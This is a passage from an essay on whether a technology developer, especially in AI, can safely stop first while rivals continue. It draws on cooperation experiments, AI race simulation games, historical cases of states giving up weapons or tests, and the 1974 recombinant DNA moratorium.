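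The sample of 44 students was small, but Herrmann and Thöni found a similar share of conditional cooperators in Russia in 2009, according to FORRT's catalogue of replications, *Are people conditionally cooperative?* The other types were distributed differently.

In the Zurich game, a free rider only made the fund smaller, but if a single developer can cause a catastrophe, even one free rider is dangerous. Among five rivals drawn at random from people like the Zurich students, the chance of at least one free rider would be about 83 per cent.

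### Going first

In leading-by-example experiments, one group member contributes first and the others see the amount before they decide. Having a leader usually raises total contributions, although some experiments have found no effect. Followers give on average about 79 per cent of what the leader gives, so they earn more than the leader, and few people are willing to take the role. But leaders usually earn no less than the average player in a group where everyone chooses at the same time, because their example prompts others to give more.

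These leaders do worse than their followers, as we would expect from premise 3 of the objection, but no worse than they would with no leader at all. The comparison with having no leader may matter more to a company that cares about its own profits, while a government that fears conquest will care more about the comparison with followers.

An early contribution can also convey information. In experiments where only the leader knew how much the fund was worth, leading by example raised contributions. When everyone knew its value, leading made no difference, which suggests that followers were responding to what the leader seemed to know rather than returning a favour. A developer that has seen alarming results in its own laboratory is in a similar position to the informed leader. Its rivals may dismiss a warning as self-serving, but they have more reason to believe it if the developer also gives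 up revenue by stopping. Stopping could therefore help with rivals who underestimate the danger, since better inspection alone would not persuade them.

Moving first can also reduce cooperation. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* reports an experiment with two players in which the more one contributed, the less the other needed to. In theory, the first mover should give little and leave the second to make up the difference. Total contributions were lower when the players moved in turn than when they chose at the same time. But some second movers punished a stingy first mover by giving less than was in their own interest, so first movers gave more than the theory predicted. First movers gained no advantage from moving first.

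This is a better model than the ordinary public-goods game for a danger that one side's caution can largely remove. If a careful leader makes everyone safer, a selfish follower has less reason to be careful. The experiment suggests that some people will resist being exploited in this way even when doing so leaves them worse off, but too few to restore the level of cooperation reached when both players moved at the same time.

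### Concessions in steps

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood urged the United States to adopt a policy towards the Soviet Union that would let it go first without risking everything. The policy became known as GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side declares that it wants to reduce tension and announces a small concession that is easy to check. It carries out the concession on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything in return, and invites the rival to respond with a concession of its own choosing. If the rival does so, the next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the initiator retaliates only enough to restore the balance and then tries again. The initiator keeps enough weapons throughout to deter an attack.

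GRIT begins as unilateral restraint and becomes conditional as the steps get larger. It addresses More's charge of unilateral disarmament by limiting how much the initiator can lose before learning how the rival will respond.

The social psychologist Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues tested parts of the method in the 1970s and 1980s. Volunteers played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against an opponent whose moves the experimenters controlled. They cooperated more with an opponent that announced conciliatory moves and then made them than with one that only copied their previous move. This supports Osgood's view that a clear statement of intent helps, as long as actions follow. The experiments are weaker evidence that the method is safe, because a volunteer who exploited the opponent could win only a few more points.

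GRIT also requires small, visible concessions. Nuclear arms reductions meet this condition fairly well, and the reciprocal American and Soviet cuts of 1991 followed a similar pattern. A laboratory that gives up a line of research may find this much harder to prove because, as Joy warned, forbidden work can look like legitimate work.

### When the danger has a threshold

In the games so far, each act of restraint does a little good. In another group of experiments, mostly inspired by climate change, players face a shared disaster that they can avoid only if they contribute enough in total.

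Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) introduced the basic game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. According to a later paper, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, each player in a group of six received €40 and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they lost the remainder with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the treatment.

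Each player's fair share of the target was €20. When the risk was 90 per cent, players who all gave their fair share kept €20 each, while players in a group that gave nothing could expect to keep only €4 each. No player could gain by dropping out if the others were giving only their fair shares, and none could meet the target alone, so this was an assurance game. But only about half of the groups succeeded at this risk, and most groups across the experiment failed. People can therefore fail to prevent a disaster that nearly all of them would pay to avoid, even when no one has a good reason to exploit the others.

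Communication helps players cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players propose a group target and make non-binding pledges of their own contributions before they chose. They divided 400 students recruited at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four treatments. Each player could buy poker chips for a common fund, ten at 10 cents each and another ten at €1 each, and every chip paid 5 cents to every player. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

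Eight of the ten groups avoided this loss when they knew both the threshold and the size of the loss. All ten avoided it when only the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20. But when the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, groups bought only 77 on average, and nine of the ten were certain to suffer the loss. The tenth had a 7 per cent chance of avoiding it but suffered it too. Results were nearly as bad when both the threshold and the loss were uncertain.

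Uncertainty about the threshold turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma by reducing what a player gained from buying one more chip. When the threshold was known to be 150, a player who withheld five expensive chips saved €5 but brought a €15 loss on everybody, including themselves. When it could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip within that range lowered the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each player. The ordinary payment added 5 cents, so an expensive chip cost its buyer €1 and returned them 20 cents, though it was worth €2 to the group.

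By the same calculation, a chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the range of uncertainty is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with narrower ranges, again with 100 students per range. The table combines their results for all the ranges.

| Where the threshold could be | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
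|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 chips | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The students were presumably similar across the rows, but their promises became less reliable as the uncertainty grew. The reliability of a rival's pledge to stop therefore depends on the situation as well as on the rival's character.

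Later work suggests the effect is less universal. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell assigned 750 people to groups of five for a ten-round version of the game. Each player started with 40 tokens and lost 90 per cent of what remained if the group's contributions fell short of the threshold. Uncertainty made no significant difference to contributions when the threshold averaged 100 tokens, half of what the group started with, but contributions were lower under uncertainty when it averaged 150.

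Some groups learned halfway through the game that the threshold was closer than they had thought, and were told its position more precisely. They then contributed much more, which made them more likely to have avoided the danger they first expected, but may have been too late to avoid the nearer one. Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment of theirs, in which a mid-game warning reduced uncertainty about the threshold without changing its expected position. A warning that cut the uncertainty by 90 per cent more than doubled the chance of avoiding disaster, while one that cut it by 70 per cent had no effect.

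Nobody knows where the threshold is for technologies such as those Joy feared, or whether there is a single one. A developer can assume that the next step is probably safe, just as a player could assume that one chip would probably not matter. Doubt about how bad a catastrophe would be seems to hinder cooperation less, at least when everyone agrees on the range of possible losses and even the smallest is substantial. Governments can agree on an artificial line, such as a limit on computing power, to show everyone where to stop. But crossing it would not in itself bring disaster, so fear of disaster would not deter anyone from doing so. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that agreements need other penalties when the natural threshold is uncertain, and cited the trade restrictions of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

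### Simulated AI races

Simulation games are less controlled than experiments but closer to real conditions. The best documented for AI is Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams represent governments and technology companies. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on about 200 hours of play across 43 games, which three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

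A game usually had 8 to 12 players, in teams of two or three. In a typical game, one team played the American government, another played the Chinese government, and the others played a technology company from each country, such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, which represented two years, a team negotiated with the others, chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort among projects on a chart of possible AI advances. Teams could keep their choices secret. They all committed to their choices at the same time, and a facilitator then decided what happened, often with the help of dice. The most advanced AI systems on the chart were powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. When a team deployed one, a die roll usually helped determine whether it was safe.

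Players rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When they did, defections were common. In some games, the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply or cheat, and made cheating harder if more effort had gone into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Agreements that rivals negotiated in a hurry near the end fared badly, and some ended in cyberattacks or fighting. The facilitators describe how often these events occurred in words such as "few" and "common" rather than with counts.

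When teams did cooperate, governments had usually imposed it by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought players were most likely to succeed when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and then made treaties with rigorous verification. Some games also went better because players paused before reaching the most advanced systems, although the facilitators thought this caution was perhaps less realistic.

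The timing of restraint made a large difference. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay, and no team did so because of an imminent safety concern, even though many of these players knew about the risks and had spent the game talking about safety. This fits the RAND team's repeated game, in which restraint weakens as the prize gets closer. It also suggests that a company planning to race now and stop at the last moment may not stop.

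The games complicate the objection from rivals in two ways. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same turn, so coming first did not always mean taking everything. Carrying on was also risky for the leader. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked to stop the leader from finishing, a danger that Katzke and Futerman also stressed. Teams stole each other's research in nearly every game, so a lead could disappear quickly.

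These findings depend heavily on the designers. The same three people helped to design the game, ran the sessions and supplied the recollections the paper is based on, and they had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They deliberately made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality. A facilitator who asks players in private whether they want to cheat may give them the idea. Players were mostly from Europe and North America, and many found Chinese roles harder to play than Western ones, so the games are poor evidence of how China would act. The participants did have more relevant knowledge than the Magdeburg students. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

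### From volunteers to states and firms

A student who exploits a partner in these experiments gains a few euros, and Barrett and Dannenberg gave each player a separate €20 so that nobody could lose money overall. It is unclear how larger stakes would change behaviour. Great wealth or power could tempt people who would share a small sum, but the risk of death could also make them more careful than the risk of losing €15 would.

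The people who decide for states and firms also answer to others. A chief executive who would personally return a rival's restraint may have investors who would not. Milinski tried to capture part of this in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* by dividing groups of 18 into six "countries" of three players. The strategies that prevailed were extortionate, meaning roughly that a player gives less than the others and relies on them to make up the difference. That result fits the objection that rivals would carry on better than the Zurich experiment did, where half the students gave more when others did. Persuasion may also fail with the least cooperative people. In another threshold game, reported in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, messages between players helped cooperative people persevere after a bad start, but committed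 free riders ignored them.

Most laboratory games also lack secrecy. In the Magdeburg experiments, every player eventually saw what every other player had given, and nobody could hide chips. In Intelligence Rising, where secret research was possible, deception was common. The settings differ in too many other ways to prove that secrecy caused the deception, but Fudenberg and Koh's models lend some support to that explanation.

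For these reasons, the proportion of students who cooperate is weak evidence of what proportion of governments would. Differences between treatments are more useful, because the experimenters changed one condition at a time and kept the kind of player the same. A government deciding whether to stop first can't choose what its rivals are like, but it may be able to make its own restraint visible, start with a concession that would do it little harm if rivals didn't reciprocate, and agree on a clear line before anyone is close to crossing it.

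## States that gave up a technology before their rivals

Governments that give up a technology can risk losing a war or an empire. Because the stakes are so high, their history is better evidence than any experiment of what happens when somebody stops first, although nobody controlled the conditions. For each case, it helps to know what a society gave up, what it lost as a result, and what its rivals did, how soon, and why.

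### Ming China, Tokugawa Japan and the Amish

The oldest of McKibben's cases is also the least clear. Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming emperors sent seven large fleets under the admiral Zheng He across the Indian Ocean, some as far as East Africa. A new emperor suspended the voyages in 1424, but his successor sent one more fleet in 1431. The court had banned private overseas trade in 1371, and smugglers evaded that ban until officials relaxed it in 1567. F. Chessa, who reviewed *Enough* for the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2004, therefore misdescribes the retreat as a self-imposed moratorium on sea trade in 1424. China gave up an expensive state programme but kept its ships, sailors and a good deal of illegal trade.

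China's retreat from ocean voyages probably saved money at first. The voyages had brought prestige and tribute but little revenue, the court wanted its soldiers on the Mongol frontier, and the restored Grand Canal could carry grain to Beijing by inland water. No neighbour had a fleet able to take advantage. Portuguese ships reached the Chinese coast in 1513, eighty years after the last voyage, and Chinese squadrons drove them off in 1521 and 1522. The naval defeat that people often blame on the retreat came four centuries after it, in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842. The retreat probably had little effect by then, and Britain had industrialised while China had not.

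Writers on relinquishment cite Japan most often. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns there in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese then abandoned them. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of the book, guns had proved superior to swords by 1575 and Japanese weapons were arguably ahead of Europe's, yet Japan gave up firearms after 1637 for more than 200 years. Perrin believed that guns had offended people by killing faster and by making the fighter matter less. He offered the story as proof that a society can go back to an older technology.

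Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, praised how Perrin told the story but could not see how it proved his claim that an economy without growth suits a prosperous civilisation. Specialists on Japan reject the story itself. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) summarises work by Japanese historians, who since the 1980s have found guns all over the country that Perrin described as almost free of them. Villagers in some major parts of the Kumamoto domain had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, according to a survey by the lord. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had 200. The 955 households on Shiiba mountain owned 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Villagers used them to hunt boar, deer and other pests. The "sword hunt" of 1588 was mainly meant to stop commoners from carrying swords, which marked out the warrior class.

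The historian Conrad Totman explained the decline of guns in warfare more simply: "Guns went out of style because war ended" (quoted by the blogger lupusyonderboy in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*). The Tokugawa shoguns had beaten their domestic rivals and kept most foreigners out, so they had little reason to improve their weapons. When Dutch traders offered flintlock pistols, which were more modern than the matchlock, the shogun showed no interest. Japan thus kept its guns but stopped improving them, mostly out of indifference.

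For two centuries, falling behind in technology did Japan almost no harm. Then in 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steam warships to demand trade, and promised to return with more. The shogunate could not resist him, and within five years it had signed treaties that let foreigners live under their own laws in Japanese ports. This weakness brought down the regime in 1868. Its successors imported Western technology as fast as they could, and Japan recovered within two generations, defeating China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

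The Amish, a Christian community living mainly in the United States, differ from both because their rivals are also their neighbours. The strictest do without cars and mains electricity. But they decide case by case, and the blog ayjay (2010) quotes a description of an Amish workshop full of power saws and drills, all running on compressed air from a diesel generator. Their restraint makes life less convenient and probably lowers their income. Everyone around them went straight on using the technologies they gave up, yet Kelly (2010), in *Lessons of Amish Hackers*, says the Amish population is growing by 4 per cent a year, which would double it about every 18 years.

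All three societies were sheltered enough to fall behind safely. China had no naval competitor nearby, Japan had the sea, and the American army and courts protect the Amish without requiring them to fight. Japan's experience suggests that such shelter can fail suddenly. McKibben's cases show that a society can decline a useful technology for generations, which some of his critics had denied. But they are poor guides for a state with a strong rival close by, or for any technology whose accidents can cross borders, as a plague can even when a country is surrounded by sea.

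### The renunciation of biological weapons

By the late 1960s both the United States and the Soviet Union had developed advanced biological weapons. The American complex included a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air testing site at Dugway Proving Ground (Tucker and Mahan, 2009, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). President Nixon's administration began reviewing its biological weapons policy in May 1969, amid public protest. On 25 November Nixon renounced the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, whatever other countries did. Some months later he extended this to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits the biologist Matthew Meselson for that decision.

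The United States lost little military strength by giving up biological weapons. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them, and its nuclear weapons could still deter an attack. It also kept the right to do defensive research, such as work on vaccines.

The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme, which dated from the 1920s. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a massive expansion under way in 1972, when Moscow signed the treaty banning such weapons. The programme became by far the largest any country had run, and it lasted at least into the 1990s. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

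Soviet planners seem to have doubted that the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, who helped to run the Soviet programme before he moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement and assumed that the work had continued in secret. American intelligence had encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret American programme, reportedly in part through a Soviet general working for the FBI and the CIA. The most thorough history of the Soviet programme is by the weapons experts Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. They concluded that Soviet officials had increased production of an anthrax weapon at least partly because they wrongly believed that the United States was doing the same, as the Bangor Daily News reported in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

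The misunderstanding explains at most part of the Soviet programme, which was already forty years old in 1969. Soviet scientists also wanted money to exploit the new techniques of genetic engineering, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote only that the deception "may have" led to the great expansion of the anthrax work. But the case does show that a government can stop honestly and still fail to convince its rival. Moscow had no inspectors at Fort Detrick, and from a distance a laboratory that makes anthrax vaccines looks much like one that makes anthrax.

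Joy admired Nixon's decision because he thought the leading country's research makes a weapon easier for other countries to copy. The Soviet programme gives that argument little support, because Moscow had its own scientists and could expand the programme without American weapons research. The argument may hold better for poorer countries, which would have found more to copy, though nobody can count the programmes that never began. The case fits premise 1 of the objection, since the Soviet Union did carry on, but not premise 3, since the United States suffered no visible loss of power from stopping alone.

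### Three attempts to stop nuclear tests

Nuclear testing offers something rare in history, which is the same two rivals facing nearly the same choice three times.

The Soviet Union was the first to suspend nuclear tests, in March 1958, when it had just finished a series and the United States was about to begin one. The Americans went ahead, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that September. In August, President Eisenhower had offered to suspend tests for a year from 31 October, when negotiations on a ban would open, if the Soviet Union did the same. Britain joined the offer. After two last Soviet tests in early November, all three countries stopped. Public alarm at radioactive fallout had pushed them towards a pause, and each gave up little by pausing because it had recently added to its knowledge.

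The arrangement had no treaty or inspectors behind it and lasted 34 months. Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States no longer felt bound by it, though it would give notice before testing. France exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union resumed testing with only a day or two of warning and set off more than 50 explosions in about ten weeks. It had clearly prepared for months. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to resume atmospheric tests. President Kennedy said the country would never again offer an uninspected moratorium. The American record was imperfect too, since scientists at Los Alamos had secretly run experiments during the pause with nuclear yields smaller than a pound of TNT.

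This is the clearest breakout in these cases. The party that prepared for it gained a head start of some months, but this did not change the balance of power. The episode also led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty within two years, so the collapse of the moratorium did not end restraint.

The second attempt began on 6 August 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the moratorium several times. The Reagan administration declined, saying it could not verify a ban and would need to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. It carried out more than 20 tests while the Soviet Union carried out none. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

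Gorbachev lost only some months of data by pausing tests while his rival continued at full speed, though many in Moscow saw the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. He also gained an unexpected opening on verification. In 1986 his government let American scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site, which few people in Washington had thought possible. The moratorium may have made the next one easier, although the end of the Cold War is a more obvious explanation.

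The United States followed the Soviet Union's third attempt to halt nuclear testing, a one-year moratorium that Gorbachev announced on 5 October 1991. France suspended its tests in April 1992. The United States carried out its last test on 23 September 1992, and a few days later Congress imposed a nine-month halt over the objections of President Bush's administration. President Clinton extended the halt and kept to it even after China tested in October 1993. France broke off its own moratorium for six more tests in 1995 and 1996. China stopped in July 1996, nearly five years after Gorbachev's announcement.

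The main change was in how much each side wanted to test. The Soviet Union was falling apart and had lost the use of its main test site, in Kazakhstan, because of local protests. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests, many times China's total, and could rely increasingly on computer simulation. A general halt preserves the lead of a country with that much data. A leader may therefore gain by stopping if its followers also stop, whereas Premise 3 treats stopping as a sacrifice by the leader.

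### The tactical withdrawals of 1991

Gorbachev's announcement of October 1991 was a response to one President Bush had made on 27 September. Bush said the United States would bring home and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,000 in all. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use in battle rather than against distant cities, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer. Gorbachev's measures, announced eight days later, were similar and in some respects broader. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992.

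A treaty on this scale would have taken years, and Bush was in a hurry. The failed coup of August 1991 had raised the fear that nuclear weapons scattered across a disintegrating Soviet Union would fall into the wrong hands. A Soviet withdrawal would make the United States safer, and withdrawing American weapons first gave Gorbachev a reason to order one. The shells had also lost most of their purpose, because their range was so short that many would have landed in countries that were no longer enemies.

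The exchange is the best historical example of the graduated concessions Osgood recommended, but it had no inspections. American officials later complained that Russia had not done everything it promised, and Russia still has many more tactical nuclear weapons than the United States. Even so, both countries removed thousands of weapons from service within a few years. Moscow followed quickly because it too feared those weapons, a situation that game theorists call an assurance game.

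### A pledge not to shoot down satellites

In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles fired from the ground, sea or air. Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites this way five months earlier, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. China had done the same in 2007 and India in 2019, and the United States had shot down a failing satellite in 2008. The United States gave up very little by making the pledge, since it already knew that its missiles worked and has more satellites to lose to debris than any other country.

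Canada joined within a month, and Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Australia and France followed before the end of the year. In December 2022 the United Nations General Assembly endorsed the commitment by 155 votes to 9. By late 2023 more than 35 states had joined, including every member of the European Union.

Almost none of the states that joined had ever tested such a weapon. Russia and China voted against the resolution and India abstained. By the end of 2024 none of the three had made the pledge, but none had carried out another destructive test either. It is unclear whether the pledge contributed to this, because these tests were always infrequent and a country gains little from repeating one. The pledge also does not cover other methods of attacking satellites. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which could do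 far more damage than a missile.

### Nuclear testing in late 2026

The restraint that began in 1991 has lasted longer than many predicted. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, but the United States, Russia and China have announced no nuclear explosion since the 1990s. In October 2025 President Trump put this in doubt when he ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests warheads, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights. Within a week Vladimir Putin asked his officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests.

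American officials then said that their rivals had already cheated. Tandon (2026) reported in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* that Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, had described a magnitude 2.75 seismic event on 22 June 2020. He thought it was an explosion that China had muffled by setting it off in a large underground cavity. China called the accusation an outright lie. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found no conclusive evidence in satellite images. The organisation that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a 1996 agreement not yet in force, detected nothing that looked like a nuclear test. But its head acknowledged that its instruments can detect only explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb.

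Yeaw said the United States would not remain at an "intolerable disadvantage", a phrase that restates premise 3. The size of that disadvantage is doubtful. Small secret tests would teach a country something, but the United States has far more data from past tests than China does. Experts interviewed for *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would too and would get a chance to catch up. If the leading country responds to suspected cheating by ending the moratorium, it may therefore help the suspected country more than the cheating did.

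In March 2026, the US undersecretary for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, and he did not rule out underground explosions (Reuters, *State Dept: US Still Assessing How to Test Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). On 1 October, Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, described an American experiment that used ordinary explosives in a tunnel. It was meant to help detect muffled nuclear tests like those China allegedly conducts. If it works, rivals would find it harder to test in secret, and it would be easier to believe a rival that truthfully denied testing.

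The moratorium was still in place in early October 2026, at least for explosions large enough to detect, but it was in more danger than at any time since the 1990s.

### Does competition select for powerful technologies?

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has given the most general reason to expect restraint to fail. He wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, the family of views that technology develops along its own path and society follows. He restated his theory in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

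Dafoe's argument resembles natural selection. Any group can ignore a new technology, but if one group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, the others must eventually copy that group or lose resources to it. In the long run, the societies that survive are those that adopted powerful technologies, even if nobody wanted this result. Historians have an old saying that technology merely opens a door, to which Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through".

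Dafoe argues that a government that imagines defeat will reform before anyone attacks it, just as an aircraft designer tests a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for the plane to crash. This is his answer to the objection that wars are rare and that most governments choose their policies without thinking of invasion. *Technological Change and the International System*, a study of how states adopted technology over two hundred years, supports part of his argument. It found that countries adopt new technologies to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. The pressure to do so varies with how power is distributed among states.

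Dafoe's main example is Japan. He says, much as Perrin did, that the shogunate gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country forgot how. The village registers that Enomoto cites rule this out. The correction does only limited harm to Dafoe's theory. If Japan's weapons stagnated because peace had removed the need for better ones, and changed quickly once Perry's arrival restored that need, then competition was driving the technology all along. Dafoe does lose his example of a people who deliberately chose another path, but this matters more to McKibben, whose argument needed one.

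Historians have long disputed similar claims about the effect of guns on politics in Europe and Japan. *Guns and Government* (2017) suggests that the determinist view is popular partly because it is simple, while its critics offer several more complicated explanations and have not agreed on one.

The modern cases fit Dafoe's theory less well. The United States gave up biological weapons while its chief rival, the Soviet Union, built the largest arsenal of them in history. The Soviet Union later collapsed, for unrelated reasons. Dafoe could reply that biological weapons give little advantage, so competition did not favor the states that kept them. That is probably true, but Soviet generals didn't think so at the time. If a technology counts as powerful only when those who reject it suffer, no case could disprove the theory. To forecast with the theory, one has to judge beforehand how much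 advantage a technology will give the winner.

The theory is also vague about how long selection takes. Dafoe said that Japan's choice was "time limited" by how long the West would leave it alone, which turned out to be more than two centuries. Selection that slow would not prevent a ten-year pause. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, thought that Japan had so long only because it was an island, and that on the steppes of Asia the fear of invasion would have forced it to keep up. A company with a competitor six months behind is in a position more like that of a state on the steppes than that of Japan.

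Dafoe's thesis added another layer of selection, by the environment, since a society can outcompete all its neighbours and still destroy the resources it depends on. This layer should favour restraint with technologies that endanger their owners. But selection works only after some groups have failed and others have survived to replace them. If the first failure kills everyone, no group is left to replace those that failed, so a society must foresee such a failure to avoid it.

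### The cases side by side

| What was given up | Cost to the side that stopped | What rivals did | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ming China: state ocean voyages (1433) | Little for a century, disputed after that | Portuguese ships arrived | 80 years |
| Tokugawa Japan: better guns (from the 1630s) | Almost none until 1853, then forced treaties | Western states kept improving weapons | Over 200 years until it mattered |
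| Amish: cars, mains electricity | Convenience, probably income | Neighbours carried on | At once |
| Nuclear tests (1958–61) | Months of lost preparation | Joined, then the Soviet Union broke out | Months to join, 34 more to break out |
| US biological weapons (1969) | No visible loss | Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme | By 1972 |
| Soviet nuclear tests (1985–87) | Some lost data | United States kept testing | At once |
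| US tactical nuclear weapons (1991) | Little | Soviet Union reciprocated | 8 days |
| Soviet nuclear tests (1991) | Little | United States followed, later China | 1 year, nearly 5 years |
| US anti-satellite missile tests (2022) | Almost none | Allies joined, but not Russia, China or India | Weeks |

Nobody in the table lost much soon after stopping, but governments tend to give up what they value least, so these cases don't show that states usually lose little by stopping. Nixon kept nuclear weapons, and Bush kept long-range missiles. No great power in the table unilaterally gave up a weapon it thought would decide the next war. The lack of such a case fits premise 3 as well as any example could, since leaders who expect to lose by stopping do not stop.

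Nine cases are also too few to support a percentage, and they aren't independent, because the United States and the Soviet Union account for six of them. They are included because they are famous. Sweden abandoned its work on a nuclear bomb in the 1960s, but people seldom mention it in arguments about relinquishment. If a government briefly considered a technology and then dropped it, the only record may be a memorandum, and if nobody pursued the technology, there is no record at all. Some failures are missing too, since the chroniclers of a conquered people may not have known which weapon those people had neglected.

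Secrecy also makes restraint look more successful than it was. In 1975 a fair-minded observer would have counted biological weapons as a success, because a treaty had been signed and both superpowers appeared to comply. Soviet violations were not confirmed until the 1990s. If Yeaw is right that the tremor of June 2020 was a nuclear test, the test moratorium is also partly a false success, and the evidence that would settle the question may stay hidden for just as long.

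## Moratoria in biology, and what became of nanotechnology

On several occasions, scientists have stopped work they thought was dangerous, often before any government told them to. They risk less by stopping than a state does, since they compete for prizes, grants and patents rather than territory. But a rival laboratory may be only weeks behind, and nobody can give orders to a whole scientific field.

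### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists in California learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 colleagues warned him that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and he put the experiment off.

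By 1974 the technique had become much easier, and Berg and a small group met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to draft an open letter. Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published it in *Science* that July as *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment until somebody had evaluated the hazards. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They advised caution with other animal DNA but did not ask for limits on the rest of the field.

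Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, the first in the history of science, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. This can be verified only for scientists who worked openly. At about this time, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to use genetic engineering in weapons, and its scientists would have been unlikely to report a forbidden experiment.

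Probably no more than a few dozen laboratories had the skill to break the moratorium. Stanley Cohen, one of the signatories, supplied many of them with the ring of DNA that carried foreign genes into bacteria, and he had already asked recipients not to use it for the experiments that worried him most. A laboratory that went ahead would have had to publish to get credit for a scientific first, and publishing would have exposed it. Laboratories also lost little by waiting. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and the resulting patents eventually earned Stanford and the University of California about $255 million.

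The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed on how to resume. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, while safer ones would need only ordinary care. A few experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the American work, turned this scheme into rules for its grantees in 1976 and relaxed them a few years later, when the feared harms had not appeared.

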